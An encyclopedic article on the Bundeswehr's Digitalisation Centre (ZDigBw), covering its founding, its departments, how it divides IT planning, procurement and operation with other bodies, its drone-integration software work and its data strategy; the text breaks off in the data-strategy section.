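# The Bundeswehr Digitalisation Centre (ZDigBw): planning, software, data and AI in Germany's cyber force

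## What the centre is and how it came about

The Zentrum Digitalisierung der Bundeswehr und Fähigkeitsentwicklung Cyber- und Informationsraum (ZDigBw) is the part of Germany's cyber force that plans digital capabilities and writes and tests software. Its English name is the Bundeswehr Centre for Digitalisation and Cyber and Information Domain Capability Development. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces together with their civilian administration, opened the centre on 1 October 2022. Its headquarters are in Bonn, and its software specialists work in the nearby garrison town of Euskirchen. At the end of 2024 it had 780 military and civilian staff. Most public information about the centre comes from the Bundeswehr and the defence ministry (BMVg), including some from the officer who set it up.

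### The organisations around it

The centre belongs to the Cyber- und Informationsraum (CIR, "cyber and information domain"), the Bundeswehr's service for cyber operations, IT, electronic warfare, military intelligence and geoinformation. In military usage, a domain is a space in which forces operate, such as land or sea. Germany defines this one broadly, to include computer networks, the electromagnetic spectrum that radios and radars use, and the "information environment", where armed forces compete over how people understand events. CIR has existed since April 2017. According to the Bundeswehr's January 2024 brochure *Cyber- und Informationsraum*, 14,500 people work in it. The Bundeswehr still classed CIR as an *Organisationsbereich* (organisational area) at that time, but by December 2024 it was using *Teilstreitkraft*, the word for a full service like the army or the navy.

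The Kommando Cyber- und Informationsraum (KdoCIR) in Bonn leads CIR. It plans and runs CIR's operations, is responsible for running and protecting the Bundeswehr's IT system, and commands the centre. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum heads it as Inspector of CIR, a post he already held when the centre opened.

Much of the centre's work depends on two organisations outside CIR. The Bundesamt für Ausrüstung, Informationstechnik und Nutzung der Bundeswehr (BAAINBw), a civilian office in Koblenz, buys the Bundeswehr's equipment and IT and manages them in use. BWI, a federally owned company, provides IT services to the Bundeswehr; the Bundeswehr's *Strategische Leitlinie Digitalisierung* (2019) lists it as an in-house company. Broadly, the centre works out what IT the forces need, BAAINBw runs the projects that deliver it, and the ministry's Cyber/IT department supervises the work.

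Several other Bundeswehr bodies have similar names or related tasks. The Cyber Innovation Hub, which is outside CIR, looks for start-up products that the Bundeswehr could use (BMVg, 2019). It moved into new offices in Berlin in 2026, according to CPM Defence Network's *Cyber Innovation Hub der Bundeswehr eröffnet neues Office in Berlin* (2026). The Zentrum für Cyber-Sicherheit der Bundeswehr (ZCSBw), which like the ZDigBw is under KdoCIR and based in Euskirchen, protects the Bundeswehr's IT systems against attack. An organisation chart from BAAINBw (2026) shows the Innovationszentrum der Bundeswehr as part of the procurement office.

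### The CIR 2.0 restructuring

The centre is a product of CIR 2.0, a reorganisation of the whole service that began only a few years after CIR was set up. Commander Anne Malucha, the project's officer for change management, gave the reasons in the Bundeswehr's 2022 special issue *CIR 2.0*. CIR had to start work quickly in 2017, so the Bundeswehr moved existing structures into it almost unchanged. Many people kept their old habits and went on thinking within their own specialism. CIR then received additional tasks while the Bundeswehr as a whole turned back towards defending Germany and its allies, and it seemed doubtful that the existing structures could cope.

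In 2019 and 2020 CIR therefore analysed its own structure to find room for present and future tasks with its existing staff. The analysis showed too many levels of assessment and decision-making, too little agility, and a rigid training system split by specialism. It also showed that CIR lacked a focus on digitalising the Bundeswehr.

In April 2021, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, then defence minister, approved the outline of a new structure that abolished two large commands, the Kommando Strategische Aufklärung (strategic reconnaissance) and the Kommando Informationstechnik (IT). KdoCIR would lead all CIR forces directly, and the units below it would carry out the work. The posts this freed would go to specialist tasks. The Bundeswehr made the change in stages. KdoCIR, the cyber security centre and the new digitalisation centre took up their new structure on 1 October 2022. Two new commands,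 one for reconnaissance and effects and one for IT services, were due in April 2023, and the project was to run until 2025.

The digitalisation centre was created to address the lack of focus on digitalisation. Malucha, an officer working on the reform, wrote that it would bring all of CIR's digitalisation expertise together in one place. Malucha's account explains the reform's purpose but gives no figures on whether decisions became faster.

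### The founding

The centre was formed from most of KdoCIR's planning department in Bonn and the Zentrum für Softwarekompetenz der Bundeswehr, the software competence centre in Euskirchen. The Euskirchen staff had experience in developing and integrating software and in testing it before acceptance. The merger put the people who plan requirements and those who write and test software under one commander. KdoCIR kept a department for CIR planning and Bundeswehr digitalisation, which draws up the guidelines for implementing digitalisation.

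The future centre began working in a provisional structure in August 2021, more than a year before it opened. This structure was close to the planned one, so staff could settle their procedures and correct the design from experience. Brigadier General Armin Fleischmann led the set-up staff. He had headed KdoCIR's planning and digitalisation department, one of the centre's predecessors, from 2017 to 2021, according to a CV from Universität der Bundeswehr München (2023).

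The Bundeswehr also gave the new centre a share in planning and providing AI for operations, according to a Bundeswehr brochure on the Euskirchen garrison dated December 2024. In the 2022 special issue, Fleischmann had described the task more modestly, as expert support for introducing AI for operational use into the Bundeswehr's IT services.

The centre was only provisionally able to work when it opened. Fleischmann expected it to reach full operational capability in 2024, provided enough qualified staff arrived in time. This condition was hard to reconcile with CIR 2.0, which had assumed that CIR must manage with its existing staff. A planned long-term partnership with BWI was meant to give the centre access to additional staff. In its sixth report on digitalisation, BMVg described the centre as an essential new actor. The Euskirchen brochure, published at the end of 2024, does not state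 whether the centre had reached full capability.

### Two jobs under one name

The centre's long name combines two different jobs. One is *Fähigkeitsentwicklung Cyber- und Informationsraum*, or capability development for CIR, in which the centre identifies what its own service cannot yet do, states the requirement and plans how to meet it. The fields include military intelligence, electronic warfare, geoinformation and "operational communication", the Bundeswehr's term for influencing audiences in an area of operations. Fleischmann gave an example of such a capability, which is to keep an opponent out of the Bundeswehr's networks and weapon information systems while restricting the opponent's use of its own.

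*Digitalisierung der Bundeswehr* is much broader and also covers the IT of the army, the navy, the air force and the civilian administration. CIR is the central *Bedarfsträger* for cyber and IT, the body that states the Bundeswehr's requirements in that field. The Planungsamt, the Bundeswehr's planning office, has this role for other equipment, which is why a chart in the 2022 special issue labels the centre a "small" Planungsamt.

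The centre helps to build the digitalisation platform, the ministry's approach of planning standard IT services once and reusing them across projects. The ministry organises the platform in nine cluster programmes. The centre also advises the rest of the Bundeswehr on digital projects that draw on the platform. Fleischmann named the army's large programme for digitalising land-based operations and the German Mission Network as examples.

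It is less clear how much authority the centre has over IT in other parts of the Bundeswehr. In 2022 Fleischmann presented it as the central point of contact for coordinating digitalisation planning across all the Bundeswehr's organisational areas. Two years later, in the Euskirchen brochure, the Bundeswehr described it as coordinating digitalisation within its own service, along with the aspects of digitalisation specific to the armed forces. For the other areas it was a "competent" partner in discussions about developing and buying digital equipment. In the same brochure, KdoCIR has the leading role as "driver of digitalisation" and the centre supports it. The later description is narrower and fits the centre's place in the hierarchy better, because a one-star command can advise the army on its software but has no obvious way to overrule it.

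### Departments

The centre has five departments. The following account of their tasks comes from Fleischmann in the Bundeswehr special issue and describes the centre's original design.

Department I covers the staff functions that any military headquarters needs.

Department II, *Steuerung* (steering), lays the conceptual groundwork for both jobs. It collects requests for IT services from across the ministry's area of responsibility, then assesses and prioritises them. Fleischmann summed up its task as "Who needs what and when, in what quality and quantity?" The department also maintains links with the other services, NATO, the EU and outside sources of new technology, such as the Cyber Innovation Hub and CODE, a research institute at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich. It then passes its results to the other specialist departments.

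Department III, *Digitalisierung und Fähigkeitsentwicklung* (digitalisation and capability development), turns those priorities into projects. It has a competence centre for each of the nine clusters, and others for military intelligence and for effects in the cyber and information domain. The department also advises the other services on their big digital programmes.

Department IV, *Nutzerapplikationen* (user applications), develops application software, alone or with partners, and adapts software from elsewhere to the Bundeswehr's requirements. It builds prototypes on behalf of BAAINBw to test whether a requirement makes sense or to meet an urgent need temporarily. It also looks after the digital radio service that the Bundeswehr shares with police and rescue organisations, and is responsible for the centre's share of AI work.

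Department V, *Erprobung und Einführung* (testing and introduction), handles the last stage of the process. It runs test installations and a digital laboratory and checks whether products meet their technical requirements. Systems first go through a national acceptance procedure and are then tested with other countries' systems under Federated Mission Networking, a common framework for connecting allied forces' networks.

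### Sites, staff and leadership

Most of the staff work in Bonn and Euskirchen. When it was founded, the centre also had outstations in Munster, Berlin, Dresden, Munich, and Amersfoort in the Netherlands. Two of the five departments are in Euskirchen and its outlying district of Flamersheim, where the Bundeswehr uses a former leather factory. The garrison brochure does not name them, but the work it describes there (developing and integrating software, and testing products before they enter service) matches that of Departments IV and V.

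Fleischmann put the centre's staff at over 700 in 2022. The December 2024 brochure gives 780, which appears to be the latest public figure. The centre therefore grew by at most about 11 percent in its first two years, and it accounts for roughly 5 percent of CIR's personnel. Neither source gives the number of posts the centre was supposed to fill, so the figures don't show whether it got the staff that Fleischmann had said it needed to reach full capability.

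The centre sometimes appears under a shorter name, "Zentrum Digitalisierung der Bundeswehr", as in *Code statt Kaliber* (Martino, 2026), an October 2026 article on the Bundeswehr's website. This is probably shorthand rather than a sign of reorganisation. Fleischmann was already abbreviating the name in 2022, the Euskirchen brochure uses both forms, and the long form still appeared in February 2026, in the Bundeswehr University's *Visit of Deputy Commander and Chief of Staff* (2026).

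Colonel Fahl, the centre's deputy commander and chief of staff, made that visit. The last commander whom public sources clearly identify is Brigadier General Michael Volkmer. He signed the foreword to *Zeitenwende konsequent praktizieren* (2024), a paper from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. It is uncertain whether he still holds the post.

Fleischmann, who headed the set-up staff, was due to become the centre's first commander but never took command. On the day the centre opened, Fleischmann moved to the defence ministry to lead a subdivision of the Cyber/IT department. In November 2026 Fleischmann, now a major general, became deputy to Daum, the Inspector of CIR, filling a post that had been vacant for eight months (Linnemann 2026, *Nach 8 Monaten*).

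## How the centre, the procurement office and BWI divide the work

The centre plans IT for the Bundeswehr but does not buy it. The Bundeswehr's 2019 guideline on digitalisation described BAAINBw as the central buyer of IT products and services and made the office's president responsible for their readiness for operational use. BAAINBw kept the power to sign contracts when the centre was founded three years later. The ministry sets the strategy and steers the overall range of IT services, so a single requirement can pass through four organisations before anyone uses the result.

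### The digitalisation platform

The ministry, the centre, BAAINBw and BWI together build up the digitalisation platform's catalogue of standard services. The catalogue is meant to prevent every office that needs IT from starting its own project, each with its own paperwork and possibly a system that nobody else can use. BMVg's *Sechster Bericht zur Digitalen Transformation des Geschäftsbereichs des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung* (2024) compares the idea to town planning, where development plans set which buildings may stand where. The ministry's chief information officer pushes the use of standard services.

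The centre helps draw up these plans. According to the ideas paper that Bitkom published with KdoCIR and the Army Command in April 2024, KdoCIR and the centre were working on an IT "development plan" and writing reference architectures for the Bundeswehr's whole IT system and for the clusters. Reference architectures are blueprints that later systems have to fit.

A directive of 3 November 2020 introduced the clusters. Each one groups related IT services, and its cluster programme covers their planning, development and operation. BAAINBw (2026) lists offices for seven cluster programmes in the April 2026 organisation chart of its IT department:

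- infrastructure, cloud and user equipment (ICU)
- communications (COMMS)
- information security (InfoSec)
- IT management and control (ITMC)
- analytics, simulation and AI (A&S/KI)
- "community of interest" services (COI), for particular groups of users such as land or air forces
- a programme that appears only under the abbreviation CDI

The ministry counts nine programmes in its reports. The chart covers only one department, so the two missing from it may have their offices elsewhere in BAAINBw, or the ministry may have merged them with others.

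For each cluster, a section of the ministry is responsible for strategy, a competence centre in the ZDigBw for requirements, and a "programme organisation" in BAAINBw for implementation.

### From request to running service

ICU is a good example of the route a requirement takes, because it was the pilot for the cluster programmes in 2021 and covers things that almost every office uses, such as data centres, cloud services and computers.

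An office that needs computing capacity for a new application sends its request to the centre, where Department II ranks it against requests from elsewhere. The centre makes this decision, but only within a larger plan. CIR is responsible for planning the Cyber/IT part of the Bundeswehr's portfolio, and the Planungsamt combines that part with the plans for all other equipment.

The competence centre then checks whether the catalogue already contains something suitable. BMVg's *Fünfter Bericht zur Digitalen Transformation des Geschäftsbereichs des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung* (2023) describes two ways of using existing services. If several services only need configuring to work together, the IT provider's staff can do this at short notice. If the services have to go into a vehicle, ship or aircraft, the Bundeswehr sets up an integration project. A need that no existing service can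 meet has to enter the cluster programme, which the participants update once a year. The centre is also responsible for controlling requirements throughout a service's life, as a form of quality assurance.

The ministry decides whether to include a new service. A cluster programme is a document in four parts: a target picture, an entry for the Bundeswehr's planning portfolio, a catalogue of the individual segments, and an overall summary. The last two justify the need and the spending. In February 2023, eight of the nine programmes had an approved target picture, and five had the other parts ready in time for the 2024 planning cycle. Some measures were already in the medium-term financial plan.

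BAAINBw then turns the approved plan into contracts. Its IT department includes the ICU programme office and units for cloud services, data-centre space and platforms, and users' devices. Another unit handles the contracts with BWI, including those for HERKULES, the long-running programme through which BWI supplies the Bundeswehr's standard IT. A second department manages requirements and finances in dealings with BWI and coordinates BAAINBw's work on all the cluster strategies (BAAINBw, 2026).

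BWI or an outside company usually builds the service, but the centre can also write software itself or build a prototype first. One useful prototype was the learning platform Link and Learn. The Bundeswehr's schools had a patchwork of training networks, and the prototype replaced several of them, including the medical service's. It also helped to check what a permanent system would have to do. BWI was to host that system as a standard service on the digitalisation platform, and in February 2023 BMVg expected to introduce it everywhere in 2025. BMVg credits the prototype to "members of the Bundeswehr" without naming their unit, so the centre may not have built it.

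The centre is involved again during testing, through its Department V. But BAAINBw's president remains responsible for operational readiness, so the centre's test results inform the decision to accept a product but do not replace it.

BWI runs much of the finished IT. Frank Leidenberger, its managing director since 2023, said in the heise online interview *Missing link* that the company's operational services include the data centres and the wide area network. In an area of operations, CIR's own IT troops set up and run the core network. They provide "service delivery points", mobile installations that connect a field headquarters to the network. The ministry planned to reorganise the IT troops' battalions from 2025 so that they could connect headquarters anywhere.

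### The joint bodies

Two directives of 25 May 2022 laid the basis for the bodies in which the organisations meet. Each of the nine clusters has an integrated cluster team, which manages the work at agency level, and a steering group, which sets strategy and priorities and is led by the responsible section of the ministry. Above them, a cluster management board handles decisions and the portfolio of services across the clusters. The top body is a steering committee under the deputy head of the ministry's Cyber/IT department, with the heads of the other organisations as members.

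The centre takes part in this structure, but the ministry chairs both the steering groups and the top committee. BWI's position is less clear. In February 2023, BMVg listed its own Cyber/IT department, KdoCIR, the centre and BAAINBw as members of the network behind the platform. A year later, it also listed BWI, but the ideas paper of April 2024 describes BWI as supporting the network.

### What reuse is meant to save

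Joint planning of services reduces paperwork. Previously, three documents covered the target picture, the financial planning, and the justification of the need and the spending. A cluster programme combines them in one document for all services in the cluster. An office that uses a service from the catalogue does not have to make the whole case again.

BMVg estimated that reuse should also save several years compared with a new project when a service only needs simple configuration. An integration project takes longer, but its staff only have to adapt the capacity of existing services, not develop new ones. The ministry did not support the estimate with a comparison of actual projects, so it is best read as what the ministry expects of the platform.

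In the only outside check so far, the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, examined the ICU pilot and raised no objections, according to the ministry. This supports the planning method, but the check took place early, when BAAINBw's programme organisations had only an initial capability. It does not show whether users later got their services faster.

### Where the split can slow work

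No organisation below the ministry controls the whole process. The centre knows what users want but cannot sign contracts, which is the job of BAAINBw, working from requirements that others have written. If a test in Euskirchen shows that a requirement was wrong, the correction may have to go back through the planners and contract managers before a developer can act on it. A new need that misses the deadline for the yearly update may have to wait for the next one.

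BWI also answers to several parts of the defence organisation. BMVg's *Organigramm* shows a ministry section that manages the federal holding in the company. BAAINBw handles BWI's contracts, and KdoCIR depends on its services. The state therefore has plenty of influence over BWI, but changing a service may require agreement from people with different priorities.

Responsibilities within BAAINBw have moved too. In an earlier BAAINBw chart, the programme organisation for analytics and simulation was in a unit for digitalisation, but by April 2026 it was in the IT department. The centre's analytics and simulation specialists therefore had to deal with a different part of the procurement office.

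The ministry (BMVg) saw room for the organisations to cooperate better, and a working group called *Systemhaus CIR* examined how. BMVg mentioned the group in January 2024 but did not give its findings or any decision that followed.

More recent plans give an idea of how long the route takes. In 2026 the ministry set deadlines for many new administrative IT services in its *Entbürokratisierungs- und Modernisierungsagenda*, a list of 153 measures against bureaucracy. For single sign-on, which lets staff log in once for all their applications, the requirements are due after 12 months, procurement is to finish after 32, and the service is to be available everywhere after 44. The digital seal for documents has the same timetable. For software to manage workplace safety, procurement and introduction are both due after 24 months.

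These are targets for office IT, not measurements of completed projects. The same 32-month deadline appears for so many services that it looks like a general planning assumption. Even so, the ministry evidently expects fairly ordinary software to take more than three years.

### Progress by 2024

By February 2023, the centre's competence centres were in place and BAAINBw had set up programme organisations with an initial capability for every cluster. The sixth digital report, which covers October 2022 to September 2023, still describes BAAINBw's organisations as under construction. It also states that the joint bodies were working successfully, which is the ministry's judgement of its own arrangement.

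The ministry measures its digital progress each year on a five-step scale. In 2023, seven of the 19 areas it examined moved up a step, and two reached the fourth step, "implemented". The scale covers the whole defence organisation, so the centre's share of the improvement is unknown.

The Bundeswehr's centre for military history and social sciences invited 15,000 people to take part in a staff survey between October and December 2022. According to BMVg's summary, attitudes to digitalisation were positive on average, but satisfaction with it had fallen slightly since 2020. Respondents were also more sceptical that it made work more efficient, although they were more likely to think they could work with up-to-date technology. The survey began less than a month after ZDigBw opened, so it is a useful baseline for later comparisons but does not measure ZDigBw's performance.

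The ministry also gave the centre the job of agile project coaching, which helps offices run digital projects in short steps and adjust them as they go. By the time of the sixth report, coaches had held 92 project coachings in 49 offices and scheduled another 38. These figures show that offices wanted the coaching, but not whether their projects went better afterwards. On 14 July 2023 the ministry ordered the centre to provide the coaching permanently, with an initial capability from mid-2024 and full capability from early 2025. It hoped that this would fit well with the centre's other work.

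### Procurement reform

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine put pressure on the procurement system to move faster. On 25 April 2023, defence minister Boris Pistorius ordered it to prioritise speed so that troops would get a usable product as soon as possible. A state secretary's decree of the same day and an earlier directive from the Inspector General, Germany's highest-ranking soldier, had similar aims. The defence ministry (BMVg) argued that the digitalisation platform already followed the main ideas, including standardisation, fewer documents and the use of off-the-shelf products.

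In their ideas paper, Bitkom and its military partners warned that products already on the market may only fill past gaps, and that a narrow reading of "available" could stop the forces from developing. They wanted the term to include products that need some adaptation. They also called for planners to talk to companies before a competition starts and for more testing under field conditions. Bitkom's members would benefit from these changes, but the argument is not only the industry's, since one of the paper's four authors was an officer at the centre.

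A later reform, the ministry's Defence Procurement Reform Agenda, sorts purchases into three categories, according to *Flexibel beschaffen* on the trade site Spartanat. "Fast Track" is for urgent or fairly simple purchases, "Innovation" is for new technology and "Complex" is for large projects. Planners are to choose the category early. For IT, the choice should involve both the centre and BAAINBw, though the ministry was still writing the detailed concept.

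The 2026 agenda adds some changes that apply directly to IT. The ministry wants to make a risk-based release procedure standard within 12 months. BWI has to be able to keep its services running in a crisis or war by 2029, and is to take part regularly in military exercises. KdoCIR and BWI are to review BWI's services within six months and then feed the necessary changes into the cluster programmes, which thus remain the ministry's normal route for changing its IT more than five years after the directive that introduced them.

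Money has been less of an obstacle than before. The special fund that parliament approved in 2022 set aside about 20 billion euros for command systems and digitalisation. The association Bitkom estimated in *Investitionen in die digitale Bundeswehr bis 2029* (2025) that the forces' digital capabilities needed at least another 83 billion euros by 2029, and warned that Germany would not be able to defend itself by then without the money. Companies of the kind Bitkom represents would presumably receive much of it.

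### The army's digital programme

The digitalisation of land-based operations (D-LBO) equips the army with modern information and communication systems, largely by replacing hardware and software in its vehicles. The ideas paper calls it the biggest refit in the Bundeswehr's history and a litmus test for the forces. D-LBO is a poor case for judging the centre, though an obvious one for judging German military digitalisation.

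BAAINBw manages the D-LBO programme. An earlier BAAINBw chart shows the programme management there, and the 2026 chart shows one unit for the programme's contracts and another for the project and its software release. In December 2024 the office commissioned BWI to provide the initial training for administrators and operators, according to Spartanat's *Digital kämpfen* (2024). The plan at that time was to equip a first usable force, "Division 2025", with the basic version by the end of 2027.

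The army handles the users' side through its own Systemzentrum Digitalisierung Dimension Land, which coordinates digitalisation for all land forces and tests new systems under realistic conditions. In February 2023 the ministry expected to complete this centre by 2027, but the ideas paper of April 2024 gives 2028.

The ZDigBw has an advisory role in D-LBO. In 2024 it had a desk officer for the digitalisation of land and special forces, who helped to write the ideas paper, but published accounts do not mention any part of the programme that the centre delivered. The timetable therefore depends mainly on BAAINBw, the army and their contractors.

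## Software the centre writes and tests

The centre's programmers in Euskirchen write software for the forces and their weapon systems, according to Martino. Most of the publicly known work consists of interfaces, code that lets one system exchange data with another.

### Software Defined Defence

The Bundeswehr justifies this work with Software Defined Defence (SDD), the principle that military systems should gain new abilities through software updates. *Codes, die Deutschland schützen* (Martino, 2026), an interview with one of the developers, links the centre's software to SDD and gives independence as an aim.

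The ministry worked out the principle with Bitkom and two other industry associations, the BDSV for defence companies and the BDLI for aerospace companies, in a joint position paper, *Software Defined Defence* (2023). The paper deals partly with weapons already in service, where a function and the computer it runs on often form a single product. Changing the function can then mean reworking the underlying IT, which may put the vehicle or ship out of use for a long time.

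SDD puts a standard layer of software, called middleware, between the hardware and the applications. Applications communicate with it through standard interfaces, so programmers can replace one application without changing the hardware, or use the same application in several systems. The ministry and the associations compared this to the app stores on mobile phones. They also proposed containers, which package an application with everything it needs to run. In principle, the Bundeswehr could then send an update to many vehicles at once, even during an operation.

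As well as increasing speed, SDD is supposed to let systems from different manufacturers share data, for example to combine reconnaissance results from several sensors in one picture for a commander. The ministry and the associations therefore regarded the digitalisation platform and its nine clusters as a precondition for SDD, so it depends on the centre's planners as well as its programmers.

More frequent updates can close known security holes sooner, but every new way of delivering software is also a possible way in for an attacker. The position paper therefore recommends building in encryption and authentication from the start and examining how to secure the supply chain.

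In 2023 SDD was still a design principle. The ministry and the associations presented interim results and recommended pilot projects. They wanted to decide case by case whether the remaining service life of systems already in use justified the effort. A Bundeswehr app store was still a goal in February 2025, according to the Cyber Innovation Hub der Bundeswehr's *Software Defined Defence* (2025).

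### What stays with industry

Companies still build the vehicles, the aircraft and much of the code in them, and SDD does not require the Bundeswehr to write most of its own software. The ministry and the associations described the Bundeswehr's own software skills as a "catalyst" and set the condition that companies keep access to the software modules. Airbus, Helsing and the tank manufacturer Krauss-Maffei Wegmann were among the companies that helped write the paper, so it is not surprising that it protects their access.

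There are two good reasons for having some programmers in uniform, and the first is economic. The position paper acknowledges that specialised military IT sells in small numbers and at low margins. A company may have little interest in writing a small interface for a few drones. The Bundeswehr would also need a contract through BAAINBw before the company could start, so the centre's own staff can begin sooner.

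The other reason is dependence on suppliers. The research institute SWP (2025) found that armed forces are especially vulnerable to risks in the software supply chain, where a fault or attack at one supplier harms others, often the end user. Such incidents have already interrupted military operations and enabled espionage and sabotage. The Bundeswehr's own programmers can examine and repair code, but some risk remains because they will normally use outside components too.

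Liability is harder to settle. If the centre changes a module in an armoured vehicle and the vehicle's sensors then fail, the manufacturer could argue that it is no longer responsible for the system. The ministry and the associations wanted to "open" the usual manufacturers' contracts so that they state who is responsible for old and new functions, who answers for the system after acceptance, and who has the rights to its operating data. Until contracts do this, writing software that exchanges data with a weapon system is probably easier for the centre than changing the software inside it.

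### From requirement to release

The centre's developers presented their way of working at the 2023 Koblenz IT conference, an annual meeting on the Bundeswehr's IT. According to *Innovationsraum* (2023), an exhibit guide from the conference organiser AFCEA Bonn, they promised to develop quality-assured interfaces quickly, without bureaucratic overhead or highly complex requirements documents. They used agile methods, in which programmers deliver a small working version early, show it to users and improve it in short rounds.

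For example, a unit might want to see a new commercial drone's position and video in its command system, the software that shows commanders where their own and enemy forces are. Once the centre's planners have ranked the request, Department IV develops the software, alone or with a company. The drone normally sends its data in the manufacturer's own format to the manufacturer's control app, so the programmers have to write an adapter that translates the data into the command system's format. If soldiers also need to control the drone from there, the adapter has to translate their orders into the manufacturer's format.

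The next step is integration. The developers install the adapter on real equipment, with the unit's own radios and networks. Faults that did not occur on an office computer often appear then. For instance, a weak radio link may carry the drone's position but not its video.

*Verification* then checks whether the software works correctly. Here, testers would compare the drone's position on the map with its true position. *Validation* checks whether the software meets the requirement. If the position is accurate but reaches the unit too late to be of use, the adapter passes verification but fails validation. Department V does this testing, but BAAINBw decides whether to release the software for use.

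Agile development does not fit easily with this kind of testing, because testers need a written requirement to check the software against and the developers promised to keep such documents short. The ministry and the associations saw a related difficulty and wanted to work out what would have to change in procurement law and in the V-Modell, the German government's standard procedure for IT projects, which pairs each stage of specification with a stage of testing.

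The centre's developers told visitors in Koblenz that they used many quality assurance measures alongside their agile work. AFCEA Bonn's guide does not list these measures or name any interface that had reached the troops. It is therefore good evidence of the method the centre had chosen by 2023, but not of the quality of its software.

At its second stand at the conference, the centre presented an in-house project called "Von IRec zum offenen Datenraum" ("From IRec to the open data space"), which used AI to gather openly available data. The Bundeswehr was still trying to turn the project into a lasting solution. It is not publicly known whether the project ever entered regular use.

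### Digital Corvus 1

At Digital Corvus 1, a training week in Euskirchen in summer 2026, Bundeswehr programmers practised developing drone software quickly under real conditions. *Bundeswehr-Software macht zivile Drohnen kriegstüchtig* (Wegner, 23 July 2026) describes the task as connecting civilian drones to the Bundeswehr's command system. The programmers adapted ordinary commercial drones to military requirements with new software.

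The Bundeswehr drew the idea from the war in Ukraine, where developing software quickly has proved indispensable. An army that can connect almost any drone can buy what is available instead of waiting for a purpose-built military model, and it can replace lost drones with a different type.

The programmers very probably came from the centre, judging by the location and by the drone photograph with Wegner's article, which the Bundeswehr credits to the centre. In October, Martino's account of the centre's developers appeared with a picture from Digital Corvus of two soldiers in open country loading software onto a device from a laptop. Programmers who work this close to the equipment can see a fault and correct it the same day, without sending a report through several offices.

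In its favourable summary of the week, the Bundeswehr says its programmers connected the drones "in kürzester Zeit" (in a very short time). A proper assessment would need figures that are not known: the number of drone types, the hours each connection took, the number of failed attempts, and the performance of the links under jamming.

An adapter that works at the end of the Digital Corvus training week still has to pass security checks and acceptance tests before regular use, and somebody has to maintain it. Maintenance is a particular problem with commercial drones, because a manufacturer can change its data format in an update, which may break the adapter. The number in the exercise's name suggests that the Bundeswehr plans further rounds, though there is no public record of a second one.

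### C2-UMS Bw and its trials

The Bundeswehr has also developed software for using many drones together, called the Command & Control Unmanned Management System Bundeswehr (C2-UMS Bw). It combines different types of drones and weapons, along with their manufacturers' control software, in one system. *NIMBUS*, a page on a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, explains that without such software, soldiers have to work with a different control station for each type, and the screens vary greatly. Army Recognition's *Germany Accelerates Sensor-to-Shooter Links With LUNA NG Drone in Bundeswehr Trials* (2026) adds that the system is also meant to avoid dependence on a single manufacturer.

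The first trial took place in early December 2025 at the Army Combat Training Centre, on the Altmark training area in Saxony-Anhalt. According to SPARTANAT's *Testing drone swarms* (2025), the Bundeswehr for the first time made live use of reconnaissance drones together with loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area until they receive a target. The Planungsamt led the trial, with the army, the Innovationszentrum, a materials institute and the "Center for Digitalization" as partners. More than ten companies took part.

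One of them was the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which connected its LUNA NG reconnaissance drone to C2-UMS Bw. The drone can fly for more than 12 hours and at up to 5,000 metres. Through the software, the drone gave the other participants detailed information about targets and an overview of a large area. According to SPARTANAT's *LUNA NG in the Bundeswehr's network* (2026), Rheinmetall reported that the network significantly shortened the time between detecting a target and attacking it, but gave no times for either the network or the older procedure. The company was probably describing the December trial. Army Recognition dates the test to 29 January 2026, but Joint Forces News (2026) shows that this is the date of Rheinmetall's press release.

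In spring 2026 the Bundeswehr tried more complex scenarios at the Ohrdruf training area. The network attacked stationary and moving targets, and soldiers tested tactics for the Bundeswehr's new drone units. SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026) describes how an attack works. The munition circles until it receives a target over a data link, and the system displays the target to an operator, who can decide to attack it. The munition can then continue on its own, which makes it less vulnerable to jamming.

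According to the same report, the results were "positive" and the project was on schedule, but it gives no hit rates or failures. Both of SPARTANAT's reports on the trials end with a description of the Planungsamt and seem to follow its announcements closely, so they are not independent assessments. Still, two trials within five months, with hardware from several manufacturers, are stronger evidence than an exhibition stand. C2-UMS Bw was in trials in April 2026, and the Bundeswehr wanted the 45th Armoured Brigade in Lithuania to have an operational system in 2027.

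It is unclear which part of the Bundeswehr wrote C2-UMS Bw, so the software cannot yet be counted among the centre's own products. SPARTANAT credits the Bundeswehr as a whole with developing it "independently". The centre could plausibly have written it, since it has programmers who specialise in interfaces and it took part in the December trial. But the Planungsamt led both trials, and the list of partners for the spring trial does not include the centre.

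### Which command system the programmers used

The programmers in Digital Corvus connected their drones to a system that Wegner calls only the "Bundeswehr-Führungssystem" (Bundeswehr command system). This could mean C2-UMS Bw, which exists for this purpose, or equally the forces' general command software, the Mission Enabling Service Bundeswehr (MESBw).

The Bundeswehr buys the software for MESBw from Systematic. Versions for command posts and vehicles were already in use when the Bundeswehr ordered a third for soldiers on foot, according to a company announcement carried by ASDNews (2025). Rozouvan, in *Bundeswehr started planning for SitaWare Edge within MESBw in 2025*, confirmed the purchase with Systematic. If Digital Corvus used MESBw, the exercise would be a good example of the division of labour in SDD, with industry supplying the main system and the centre adding a connection the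 troops need at short notice.

In another approach, the Bundeswehr's Cyber Innovation Hub tested uDOS, a standard operating system for drones, at a former airfield in Erding. The aim was that soldiers would no longer need separate training for each type of drone (Cyber Innovation Hub der Bundeswehr's *uDOS*). C2-UMS Bw keeps and links the manufacturers' control software, whereas uDOS is meant to give different drones a common operating system. The two could complement each other, but they could also leave the Bundeswehr with two standards to maintain.

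In November 2026 Ukraine's battle management system DELTA also came under consideration. Germany wants to develop it further with its Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026). If the Bundeswehr adopts DELTA alongside its present software, the centre's programmers may have to connect the same drones again, because an adapter written for one command system will not necessarily work with another.

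## What is known of its data and AI work

The centre has contributed to the Bundeswehr's AI work from the start, and Department IV is responsible for the centre's part. Much more has been published about the rules for this work than about its results. The only AI project that clearly belongs to the centre is a tool for gathering openly available data, which the centre exhibited in 2023.

### The data strategy

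The ministry's *Datenstrategie* took effect on 14 October 2021, almost a year before the centre opened. In it, BMVg (2021) warned that AI applications, mission planning systems and simulations would fail without valid data.

In predictive maintenance, one of the uses the ministry had in mind, software compares engine running times with records of earlier breakdowns to forecast when a part will need replacing. If one squadron counts only hours in the air and another counts every hour the engine is on, the same figure has two meanings and the forecast becomes unreliable for both.

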